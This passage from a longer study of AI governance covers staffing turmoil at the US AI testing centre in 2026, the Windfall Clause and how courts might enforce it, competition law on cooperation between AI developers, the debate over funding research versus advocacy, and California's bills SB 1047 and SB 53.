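Mittelsteadt's main example is a task force that planned a national store of computing power and data for AI researchers. Congress required its 12 leaders to be technical experts. Their 104-page final report described in detail how the service would operate but devoted only two paragraphs to the problem it was supposed to solve, which was that researchers outside large companies could not afford enough computing power. Mittelsteadt calls this a question for economists. He also says market research shows that the cost of computing is usually not a major barrier, a claim that looks doubtful for anyone trying to build the largest models. His criticism of the report does not depend on this claim, because a task force with more economists would at least have examined the question.

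Mittelsteadt and Reuel and colleagues disagree less than their titles suggest. Mittelsteadt grants that the government is short of technical skill, and cites the failed 2013 launch of HealthCare.gov, the website where Americans buy health insurance. He objects to giving technologists the top positions and leaving out everyone else. Reuel and colleagues focus mostly on people who can run tests and write precise requirements. A government can have computer scientists on all its advisory committees but nobody in the licensing office who can test a model, and this evidence suggests the United States was close to that in 2023.

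The dispute is awkward for the early AI governance researchers because politicians gave a quick hearing to proposals from people close to the AI companies, while the agencies that would have to apply those proposals were short of staff. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, recommended licensing to the Senate in May 2023. Within weeks, Mittelsteadt notes, Pennsylvania legislators had introduced a bill to study the idea.

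### An American testing centre in 2026

Events at the US government's centre for testing AI show how staffing, money and turf affect each other. The centre, part of the Department of Commerce, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until the autumn of 2026. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, where "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

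In April 2026 the centre got a new director, who left within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet 2026) reports that the head of the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, then became acting director as well. The centre also stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

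Meanwhile other parts of the government were taking an interest. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a story by the news website The Information, traces the change to the spring, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. They were Michael Kratsios, who runs the science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. By October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. President Trump had also just announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the vice-president and the treasury secretary, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

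All three of Allison's models fit these facts to some degree. A rational government might want its testers close to the president while AI was causing public alarm, and some people told the Associated Press that the move could bring the centre more prominence and money. Critics worried that officials might soften or suppress its findings to please the technology industry. Someone studying bureaucratic politics would notice how many offices had gained a claim on one small team. Much of the account comes from anonymous officials, so it is too early to say which explanation is best.

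Whatever the answer, a licensing proposal that specifies only that "the government" will approve dangerous systems does not settle which official would sign the licence, or whether a superior could tell them to. If Congress had authorised this centre in 2025 to license AI models, applicants would have dealt with at least three directors within a year, and with a staff split between two buildings and working on a smaller budget than many AI start-ups have.

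Establishing the centre in law would solve part of the problem. In June 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would do this and authorise the centre's funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A statute could define the centre's duties and make it harder for an administration to reassign them, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year, and someone would have to persuade good engineers to take the jobs.

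## Contract and competition law: promises between AI developers

AI companies can bind themselves by contract without waiting for a legislature or a licensing office. A contract needs only willing parties and a court able to enforce it. The best-developed promise from early AI governance research is the Windfall Clause, under which an AI company would give away part of any extremely large profits. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) grant that taxing such profits might be better overall. They prefer the Clause for the near term because it depends on "convincing individual firms, not political majorities", and because a national tax would mostly benefit the citizens of one country. Cullen O'Keefe, the lead author, is legally trained, and the proposal contains far more law than Dafoe's research agenda.

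### Who would pay, and when

Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* that a company could promise to give humanity as a whole all its profits above some very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a contract in *The Windfall Clause*, a full report with the same title as the conference paper. An AI company would sign an agreement with one or more organisations, called distributors, which would spend the money for the general good. A distributor could be a fund whose experts look for the most effective welfare projects, or a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary.

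The payment depends on the company's annual profit before tax as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. The report's illustrative rates work like income tax brackets:

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Share of profit within this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
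| 10% to 100% | 50% |

When the report appeared, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to leave the lowest bracket. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06 per cent of gross world product. In the report's example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when the world economy is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 per cent of the next $2.412 trillion and 20 per cent of the remaining $2.32 trillion. That comes to about $488 billion for the year, or nearly 10 per cent of its profit.

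### Why a company might sign

O'Keefe and his co-authors expected that signing would bring a company goodwill from customers and help it recruit researchers, many of whom prefer socially responsible employers. Governments might also be less inclined to tax the company heavily or seize it. These benefits would begin immediately, and any cost would come decades later.

To estimate that cost, O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company in 2019 had a 1 per cent chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit by 2060, and that it would then owe $488 billion a year for ever. Discounted at 10 per cent a year, the expected cost in 2019 is $649 million, roughly 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave away that year. O'Keefe and colleagues multiply by 0.9 for each year of delay, whereas the standard method of dividing by 1.1 gives about $1.08 billion.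 Even this is a modest sum for a large technology company.

The low expected cost also matters in law. Directors of an American company must act in its interests, so a shareholder might sue to stop them from giving away hundreds of billions of dollars. The report concentrates on Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Delaware courts allow reasonable gifts to charity and generally defer to directors' business judgement. O'Keefe and his co-authors argue that a court should judge the promise by what the directors could expect when they made it. They compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, shortly after investors valued the company at $100 million. The options eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax, but they were a reasonable reward at the time. A shareholder would also have only about three years from the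 signing to bring a case.

For the same reason, companies have to make the promise before a windfall looks likely. As the odds of a windfall rise, the promise becomes more expensive, and a company that already expects the profits has little reason to sign.

The report's legal appendix carefully examines one danger, that shareholders might stop a company that is willing to pay. It covers whether the promise is binding, whether a court would block the payments and how long shareholders have to object. It has no comparable discussion of what a court would order if the company itself refused to pay.

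### What an English court could order

In *England & Wales & Windfalls*, part of a series on the Clause in common law countries, a law student agrees with O'Keefe that directors could lawfully sign it. The student worries most that a company could later break the promise and leave the distributor without an adequate remedy.

Damages are the usual remedy for breach of contract. An English court tries to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. But it compensates only for losses that both parties could see, when they made the contract, were not unlikely to result from a breach. If a loss depends on an uncertain event, the judge estimates the chance of that event and treats it as zero if it amounts to "remote speculation". A distributor suing shortly before a windfall would therefore have to persuade a judge that a single company was about to earn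 more than 1 per cent of the world's income. Most of the evidence would be technical and held by the company.

The distributor could instead ask for specific performance, a court order to do what the contract promised. English judges grant this at their discretion, usually when money cannot replace the thing promised, as with land or an unusual object. The Windfall Clause is a promise of money, so a judge may decide that damages are adequate, even if they turn out to be tiny. Judges also refuse specific performance of a promise for which the company receives nothing in return, and they will not order a company to break a contract with an outsider who dealt with it in good faith.

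This last rule creates a loophole. Suppose a large shareholder in company A privately believes that one of A's divisions has an 80 per cent chance of producing a windfall. The shareholder persuades A to sell the division to company B, which has not signed the Clause. B pays in its own shares, which A passes on to its shareholders. To undo the sale, the distributor would have to prove what the division was worth, that A had broken its duties and that B had acted in bad faith.

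O'Keefe and his co-authors had anticipated a sale and thought it would do little harm. The price counts towards the seller's profit, so the Clause applies to it. If two-thirds of an asset's value would go to the distributor, two-thirds of the sale price would too, and the shareholders would lose by accepting less than the full value. This reasoning holds if the market values the asset correctly. If the market undervalues it, A records only a small profit, while its shareholders keep the later windfall through their shares in B. English courts can disregard a sham company and reverse some below-value sales meant to cheat creditors, but the distributor would again have to prove what the asset was worth.

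The objection is much weaker once a company has earned the windfall, because the amount owed can then be calculated. The student does not expect judges to dismiss that amount as speculative. The danger is greatest in the months or years before, when only insiders know what the company has.

### When breaking the promise is cheaper

Economists and lawyers call it efficient breach when a party breaks a contract because doing so costs less than keeping it. Let S be the sum the company would owe under the contract, p the chance that it loses in court, A the award if it loses, and F its legal fees. Leaving aside its reputation, the company can expect to save money by breaking the contract if pA + F is less than S.

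The figures in the following example are invented. A company expects to owe $100 billion and would spend $1 billion on legal fees.

| Situation | Chance that the company loses | Award if it loses | Expected cost of breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge considers a windfall remote speculation | 60% | $0 | $1 billion |
| The judge puts the chance of a windfall at 5% | 60% | $5 billion | $4 billion |
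| Experts put the chance of a windfall at 80% | 60% | $80 billion | $49 billion |
| The profits are already in the accounts | 95% | $100 billion | $96 billion |

By breaking its promise, the company saves at least $96 billion in the first two cases but only $4 billion in the last, which may not be worth the scandal. Nearly everything it saves is money that the distributor loses. The usual defence of efficient breach therefore fails here, because it depends on the injured party receiving full compensation, so that nobody is worse off.

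The analysis of English law was written by a student, who advised anyone planning to use the Clause to consult an experienced barrister and dropped the project in 2023. American courts read a duty of good faith into every contract, while English judges have been reluctant to enforce such duties even when the parties write them down. But American courts also refuse to award damages that are too uncertain and treat specific performance as discretionary, so a contract under Delaware law would probably face a milder form of the same problem.

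### The search for loopholes

Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, made a related argument in 2020. He imagined a company that earns $11 trillion in a year and could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the Clause for that year alone. If the Clause's drafters had an extravagant budget of $10 million, the company could outspend them by a million to one.

Leike doubted that any legal system had faced a million-to-one imbalance in spending. In the 1990s, American states won a $206 billion settlement from tobacco companies, and the states' lawyers' fees exceeded $8 billion. At that ratio, the companies would have spent only about $8,000. In the "McLibel" case, McDonald's sued two campaigners who had about £30,000 for a ten-year dispute. The company reportedly spent several million dollars, which was less than a thousand times as much. The campaigners lost, although the judge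 upheld some of their claims, and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled that the lack of legal aid had made the trial unfair.

Leike's figure of $10 trillion fits Bostrom's version of the Clause, in which the company gives away everything above a trillion dollars. Under the 2020 brackets, with a world economy of $100 trillion, the company would owe about $2.3 trillion, still an enormous incentive. A more serious weakness is that Leike compares the cost of drafting a contract with the cost of attacking it in court, whereas both of his precedents compare what two sides spent on the same dispute.

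O'Keefe was not convinced by the argument, partly because legal spending has diminishing returns. After a company has hired the best lawyers and examined all the evidence, another billion dollars will not do much to change a judge's mind. He also wanted the contract to name one recipient, or a few, with a strong interest in suing, and to make the company pay the recipient's legal costs. The tobacco case supports him on this point. The states' lawyers worked for a share of the winnings, so a claimant with a good case does not need billions in advance. (Leike's argument also helped to prompt O'Keefe's later work on AI systems that follow the law.)

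The 2020 report notes that a company with a windfall would be among the most powerful organisations in the world and might bribe or threaten judges and legislators. It suggests choosing courts in countries with reliable enforcement, and even giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in a lawsuit. But it says that a contract cannot ensure the survival of the rule of law.

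### Repairs to the Clause

Because judges may be sceptical, the contract could leave the value of a lost windfall to a panel of experts, whose decisions English courts rarely overturn. But the company would want sceptics on the panel, experts disagree widely about the speed of AI progress, and the company would still know more than any of them. The parties could instead declare in the contract that a windfall is a realistic possibility, so that the company could not later deny it. The student thought a court would probably strike out such a declaration as a penalty, because it could lead to damages out of all proportion to any legitimate interest of the distributor.

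Paying in shares looks more promising. English courts treat some company shares as unique, so they are more likely to order a company to hand them over. O'Keefe and his co-authors had suggested shares because investors might avoid a company that has to give away its largest profits, and a less public-spirited rival could then win the race. If the distributor held shares instead of a claim to cash, the company could offer new investors a class of shares with a better claim to the windfall. But a company that kept issuing such shares could reduce the distributor's portion to almost nothing.

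O'Keefe later favoured issuing shares on the day of signing, when they would be worth very little, and placing them in a trust. The distributor would then already own something and depend less on a promise the company might break decades later.

The contract should also give the company something in return for its promise. For example, the distributor might agree to publicise the company's generosity. This matters less in the United States, because many courts enforce promises to charities even when the charity gives nothing back, though California and New York require the charity or someone else to have acted on the promise. In England, a formal deed can make a gift binding, but courts still could not order specific performance.

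*England & Wales & Windfalls* also recommends stating the contract's purpose at the start and forbidding particular ways of avoiding payment. It suggests requiring the company to give a day's notice before exchanging its technology for shares, which would give the distributor time to ask a court to stop the deal.

These changes would make the Clause harder to escape but also less attractive to sign, since a company gives up more when it hands over shares or lets outsiders watch its deals. O'Keefe and his co-authors wrote that they were not very confident that companies should adopt the Clause, and hoped that its faults would at least start a useful discussion.

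### How competition law treats agreements among rivals

The Windfall Clause can work with a single signatory, but addressing a race between developers requires promises from several of them. *Racing to the Precipice* recommended that teams build trust, merge and, in some conditions, share what they know about their capabilities. A competition authority might investigate any of these steps.

In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield (2021) examined fourteen forms of cooperation between AI companies, mainly under European Union law. Shin-Shin Hua was a practising competition lawyer, and Haydn Belfield was a Cambridge researcher in the field's early circle. They concluded that most cooperation can stay within the law if companies design it carefully.

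The main European rule is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It forbids agreements between independent businesses that may affect trade between member states and that have the object or effect of restricting competition. An informal understanding is enough, and so is a "concerted practice", in which rivals knowingly cooperate instead of taking the risks of competition. Companies can break the rule by agreeing on a plan that they never carry out. For the most harmful agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, competition authorities do not have to prove an actual effect on the market.

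Companies can still defend a restrictive agreement if they prove that it meets four conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- The restrictions are indispensable to achieving it.
- The parties do not gain the power to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

American law is similar. Under the Sherman Act, courts condemn outright price-fixing, market-sharing and limits on output among competitors. They judge other agreements with a plausible benefit by the "rule of reason", which weighs that benefit against the harm to competition.

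The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, and private claims can be larger. In Britain, a claim on behalf of 46 million consumers sought £14 billion from Mastercard. The Commission can also act against a company based in California or Beijing if its conduct affects trade in the EU. Even if the authorities sympathised with a safety agreement, a competitor that had fallen behind could complain about it.

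### A promise to stop competing

Hua and Belfield give the most attention to a promise in OpenAI's 2018 charter. If another project that shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

A company that makes such a promise on its own does not break Article 101, which covers only agreements. But if its rivals published similar promises in reply, the Commission might infer a common understanding. In 2016 it took the preliminary view that container shipping lines had broken Article 101 by publicly announcing future price rises, although it had no evidence of direct contact between them. Hua and Belfield therefore advise OpenAI not to contact competitors to persuade them to adopt the promise.

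Carrying out the promise could separately breach competition law. EU law automatically exempts some joint research, but under the version in force in 2021, companies improving an existing technology qualified only if their combined market share was no more than 25 per cent. A leading AI developer and its new partner might well exceed that. There is no such limit for an entirely new product, provided that the agreement does not restrict output or eliminate competition in innovation. Hua and Belfield recommend that companies start cooperating early, leave enough rivals outside the arrangement and move the assisting company's staff to safety research instead of closing its AI work.

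This is sound advice for avoiding a fine, but it makes the promise less effective against races, because a developer that cannot ask its rivals to sign can only hope that they will make the same promise.

The Windfall Clause has a milder version of the problem. *England & Wales & Windfalls* considers what might happen if many developers signed and loudly encouraged others to follow. The British competition authority could conceivably treat this as a concerted practice, because a company that has promised away part of its profits has less to spend on research. The promises would then be void, and a company facing an enormous payment would have a strong reason to argue that they were. The student calls this reading a stretch but still advises companies not to publicise their signatures loudly. Yet O'Keefe and his co-authors expected much of the benefit of signing to come from publicity.

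### Sharing safety work

Cooperation limited to safety is easier to defend. Developers could tell each other about accidents or agree on common safety tests, while each still decided for itself what to build and when to sell it. The main risk is that they reveal too much else, because exchanges that make a rival's commercial behaviour more predictable can break Article 101. It is safer, for example, to share a description of a dangerous flaw than the launch date of the model that has it.

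In the United States, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to judge joint research by the rule of reason. It also reduces the potential damages for companies that notify the authorities of their project. A 2026 Mercatus Center paper gives the economic argument for leniency, which is that research benefits many people besides the company that pays for it. That argument is at least as strong for safety research, since a method that prevents a disaster helps everyone.

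Companies have nonetheless been cautious. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes AI laboratories' fear that working with competitors will lead to an investigation. It quotes Anthropic, which wanted clearer antitrust rules on whether and how laboratories could collaborate on safety standards. Official guidance could resolve much of this uncertainty at little cost. Britain's competition authority already gives companies free, non-binding opinions on new questions.

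### The 2026 calls to pace development

A joint slowdown is much harder to justify than a shared safety test. In 2026 leaders and staff of AI companies called for the industry to pace AI development. The rules Hua and Belfield described five years earlier would apply to any private agreement to do so. Article 101's examples of forbidden agreements include those that limit production or technical development, and a pact to delay the training or release of new models would limit both.

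The companies would have to meet the four conditions for an exemption. They could argue that consumers benefit from fewer accidents, and that the restriction is indispensable because a company that slows down alone may lose to a less careful rival, as in the race model. The condition on eliminating competition is the hardest to meet. If the pact leaves out one leading developer, that developer can win by cutting its precautions. A pact that includes all of them would do the most to end a race, but the law is least likely to exempt it because little competition would remain at the frontier of AI.

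A developer may decide on its own to slow down, and may take its rivals' announcements into account. A chief executive who publicly offers to slow down if named competitors do the same comes closer to the conduct in the shipping case. Companies could also agree on a safety standard that every new model must meet before release, and let each developer meet it at its own speed. This would be easier to defend than a common timetable because a company with better safety methods could still get ahead.

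The safest course is for developers to ask governments to set the pace of AI development. Since 1961, American courts have generally protected competitors who lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition. If a law then required every developer to slow down, companies would be obeying it rather than agreeing among themselves, and most of the antitrust problem would disappear.

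## Legislatures: the distance from a policy idea to a statute

A law that sets the pace of AI development must first pass a legislature. O'Keefe and his co-authors preferred the Windfall Clause partly because it avoided this step, and Dafoe's agenda had no heading on legislatures. Researchers who did recommend new laws often stopped at the recommendation, with most of the work of turning it into a statute still to do.

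### What a proposal needs

To turn the idea of government licensing for the most powerful AI models into American law, a bill must specify which models require a licence, which official grants it, what evidence a developer must supply and what happens to a company that ignores the rule. Congress employs professional drafters, but they can't finish the bill until a member's staff have made the main choices.

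The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small lobbying group in Washington, wrote a bill of this kind in 2024. Congressional staff often asked which department would run the new office, so CAIP's employees had to study the organisation charts of three departments. People at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told them that it was not a regulator and that its staff did not want it to become one. They could not have learned the staff's view from the academic literature. CAIP concluded that the Department of Commerce would need a new office, and a bill that Senator Mitt Romney introduced that December would also have created one there.

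A member of Congress then has to introduce the bill, and a co-sponsor from the other party improves its chances. Committee chairs decide which bills get a hearing and a vote, so a chair can kill a bill by not scheduling it. In 2023 and 2024, fewer than 300 of roughly 16,000 bills became law, although parts of others passed inside larger bills such as the annual defence act.

The House can pass a bill by simple majority. In the Senate, opponents can usually block a vote unless 60 of the 100 senators agree to end debate. Both chambers must pass the same text, and if the president vetoes it, Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override him.

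A licensing scheme needs more than a signed law to operate. Congress has to give an agency authority and money, and the agency has to find staff, which Guha and colleagues showed to be hard. The agency generally has to publish draft rules and respond to comments before the final rules take effect. Companies can then ask a court to strike down the rules.

If a proposal has an 80 per cent chance of getting through each of seven independent stages (text, sponsor, committee, votes, signature, agency and court), its chance of getting through all seven is 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent. Few real bills have close to an 80 per cent chance in committee.

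### Counting researchers and advocates

Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP's executive director, argued in 2025 that people worried about catastrophic risks from AI had put their money into the wrong part of this process. He had studied political science at Yale and law at Harvard, and had worked on product safety lawsuits. He also had an interest in the question, since most of the large funders had turned CAIP down and he began publishing his critique while appealing for money to keep the organization open.

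Green-Lowe estimated that the United States had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers on AI governance and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He based the estimate on organisations' websites and LinkedIn. He counted people with titles such as "fellow" or "policy analyst" as researchers and people in government relations or communications as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups according to their teams' work. He left out government employees, most professors, technical safety researchers and organisations that mainly recruit or raise funds.

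He also left out CAIP's own ten staff, as well as three British institutes whose research bears on American policy. The next table shows how much these choices change the result. The first and third rows are Green-Lowe's estimates, and the other two follow from his figures.

| Version of the count | Researchers | Advocates | Researchers per advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
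| With CAIP's ten staff as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| With credit for researchers' part-time advocacy | About 180 | About 65 | 2.8 |
| With 64 researchers at the British institutes | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |

Researchers outnumber advocates in every version of the count, but every version relies on job titles, so an analyst at a Washington think tank who briefs congressional staff every week counts as a researcher. Green-Lowe used short biographies to decide quickly who worked on AI governance. He offered the list of names only on request, so outsiders cannot easily check his classifications.

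The count also groups people by the work they do rather than by what they studied, so a philosopher who lobbies senators counts as an advocate. It therefore cannot show whether the field had too many philosophers or too few lawyers.

Green-Lowe then examined the staff of five funders: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, Macroscopic Ventures, Longview Philanthropy and Open Philanthropy. For political advocacy, he counted one person with clear experience as 1, five borderline cases as 0.5 each and ten people with minor experience as 0.15 each, for a total of 5. For research, he counted 15 people as 1 each, and the five borderline cases and three of the people with minor political experience as 0.5 each, for a total of 19. The weights are arbitrary, but the contrast would be starker if only the clear cases were counted, at 15 researchers to one advocate.

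Green-Lowe suspected that funders with research backgrounds preferred research because they understood it better and knew the people who did it. The census is consistent with this explanation but cannot prove it, and he acknowledged that he could not know the funders' motives.

He argues for changing the ratio by ranking each kind of work by its distance from a binding rule. Legislators and regulators make the rules, so they are at level 0. Advocates who persuade them are at level 1, and people who draft bills for the advocates are at level 2. A paper on where to set a threshold in someone else's bill is at level 3, and a general study of AI risks is at level 4. Work at level 4 helps only if people at all the lower levels pick it up, and there were fewer than 60 advocates to do this. Green-Lowe estimated that a typical congressional staffer had 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. In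 December 2024 he met with at least five congressional offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers.

### Eleven proposals without a draft

Green-Lowe also listed eleven "orphaned" policies that had few or no champions and that, as far as he knew, nobody had worked out in enough detail for a decision-maker to adopt.

| Proposal | What was missing in 2025 |
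|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Sample wording for a company's charter or bylaws |
| Antitrust waiver for safety talks | A letter for the responsible official to sign |
| Strict liability, under which victims need not prove negligence | Wording for each of the 50 states |
| Visas for AI researchers | A bill or regulation that defines who qualifies |
| Compulsory insurance for developers | Minimum cover, deductibles and exclusions |
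| Public grants for safety research | A sum, and a programme able to spend it |
| International crisis hotline | Staff, authority and a plan in case China does not answer |
| Monitoring of large computing clusters | Inspectors, penalties and cost estimates |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | The text of a treaty or a national ban |
| Industry safety standards | Checklists, and pressure on companies to comply |
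| Outside researchers' access to models | Minimum terms, and a pledge for companies to sign |

Some of these were further along than the label suggests. Senator Tom Cotton had introduced a bill on verifying the location of advanced chips, for example, and a member of CAIP's board had published a detailed analysis of liability. But the label is fair for the Windfall Clause. The 2020 report had a careful legal appendix, but five years later a willing company would still have had to draft its own clause.

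CAIP's record suggests that drafting bills and lobbying are not enough either. In about two years it held 406 meetings with congressional offices and published a full model bill, under which private auditors would examine advanced models and a small government office could block their release. Three offices accepted its changes to their bills, but none of those bills passed. CAIP closed in 2025 for lack of money.

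### Why funders put research first

Open Philanthropy, the largest of the five funders, had explained its preference in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* in late 2020. It described "sign uncertainty", which means not knowing whether achieving a goal would do good or harm. For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risks, or it might shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards.

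Suppose a funder makes a $1 million grant that has a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 40 units. If it also has a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units. A failed research grant usually wastes only the money, but successful advocacy for a bad law can do lasting damage because Congress seldom repeals laws.

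Green-Lowe expressed the value of a movement's work as roughly Q × P, where Q is the quality of its ideas and P is the power of its advocacy. He used the formula to show that good ideas achieve almost nothing when P is close to zero. But Q can be negative, in which case increasing P makes matters worse. The dispute is therefore about whether anyone knew enough by 2025 to be confident that Q was positive. Green-Lowe thought so, at least for modest rules that require a developer to consult an auditor, an insurer or a regulator before releasing a very expensive model.

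Open Philanthropy also gave an example of research that became law. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, two foundations paid for work on the security of its nuclear weapons. The president of one foundation arranged a meeting where Ash Carter presented the results to Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican. The senators' staff were already working on a similar plan, and three of them stayed after the meeting to draft a bill with Carter. Nunn recalled that they built a consensus in the Senate within three or four weeks. By 2013 the resulting programme had helped to eliminate more than 7,600 nuclear warheads.

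This story supports Green-Lowe's view almost as much as his critics'. The research was essential, but Carter also briefed the senators and helped write the text. Two influential sponsors from different parties were also ready to act. In Green-Lowe's terms, Carter worked at levels 1, 2 and 3 within a month.

Open Philanthropy funded groups close to government as well as scholars far from it. Of the 22 grants on its 2020 list that went almost entirely to AI governance, at least ten were for think tanks and consultants based in Washington. Many of their staff would count as researchers in Green-Lowe's census, although they work close to officials.

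Luke Muehlhauser, who led these grants, did not reply to Green-Lowe's census point by point, but he describes the work differently in *lukeprog's quick takes*. He agrees that a lack of political will is the greatest barrier to reducing AI risks. He credits most of the concrete progress, such as export controls on chips and the European code of practice for AI developers, to dozens of people who worked for years out of public view. He says that good opportunities to fund right-leaning policy groups are scarcer than money. A critic in the same discussion answered that Open Philanthropy did not know the people who could do such work, and that its main donor was unwilling to pay for some of it.

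American tax law may also explain the ratio. Groups that mainly lobby, as CAIP did, usually cannot receive tax-deductible gifts, and many foundations cannot support them. One commenter doubted that this fully explained it, since some private donors face no such limits. The same commenter advised caution about any group that all the major funders had rejected, because funders often have private information and little reason to criticise a group in public. A former CAIP employee conceded that the group had hired too quickly and that two founding members had left early. People who knew the funders told the employee that CAIP's own failings were the main reason it could not raise money. The employee came to give those failings more weight, but still also blamed funders for favouring research and holding advocacy to too high a standard.

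Other readers worried about party politics. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required some developers to report their safety tests, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. One commenter argued that technocratic advocacy to a single administration had turned Republicans against measures they had been fairly neutral about. Green-Lowe agreed that the order had been a mistake, but he took it as a reason to find sponsors in both parties.

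In a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a more general argument for having waited. He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might one day help to make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but much less clear how these dangers would appear or how to test for them. A law written then, he argues, could easily have required useless paperwork. This problem is usually called the Collingridge dilemma, in which the effects of a technology are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily.

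Green-Lowe is right that a field with hundreds of researchers should have produced more draft bills. His claim that the necessary research was complete is harder to accept. California had already tried to legislate, and after its first attempt failed, new research helped shape the second.

### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced California's Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. California lets outside groups formally sponsor bills, and three sponsored this one, including the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. The bill therefore started with a complete text and people whose job was to get it passed, both of which Green-Lowe's eleven proposals lacked.

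The bill applied to AI models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and an early amendment limited it to models that also cost more than $100 million. Developers would have to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from biological or nuclear weapons, or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. The original bill also created a Frontier Model Division, a state office that would oversee developers, and required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury.

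Meta, Google, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that the bill would hurt universities and open-source developers, who build on models that larger companies release. Eight California Democrats in Congress asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill if it passed, and Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, also opposed it. Supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 100 employees of AI companies.

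In August the Assembly's appropriations committee passed the bill with major amendments, several of them in response to a letter from Anthropic. The committee removed the Frontier Model Division, leaving a small board with narrower duties. It also removed the threat of perjury charges and stopped the attorney general from seeking penalties before a model had caused harm or an imminent danger. The bill now required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms, rather than give "reasonable assurance" that they would not occur. Courts have applied the "reasonable care" standard in negligence cases for generations, so judges would have had precedents for it.

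Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI and the members of Congress still opposed it. Wiener had given up the new regulator, the part of the bill closest to what many researchers recommended, and had won over only one major developer.

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. An override required two-thirds of each chamber, or 54 of 80 members in the Assembly. California's legislature had not overridden a governor in more than 40 years.

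Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The first objection has some merit, given Guha and colleagues' doubts about licensing only a few large models. But it is an argument for a broader law, which many of the bill's opponents would have fought even harder.

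### What SB 53 kept

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise the state on AI. Its leaders were Li; Jennifer Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court who holds a doctorate in political science. Their June 2025 report recommended that developers disclose more and that the state protect whistleblowers and collect reports of accidents. Wiener built much of this into a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

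| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Those whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harms | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new model |
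| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Accident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Largest penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used for training, and more for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

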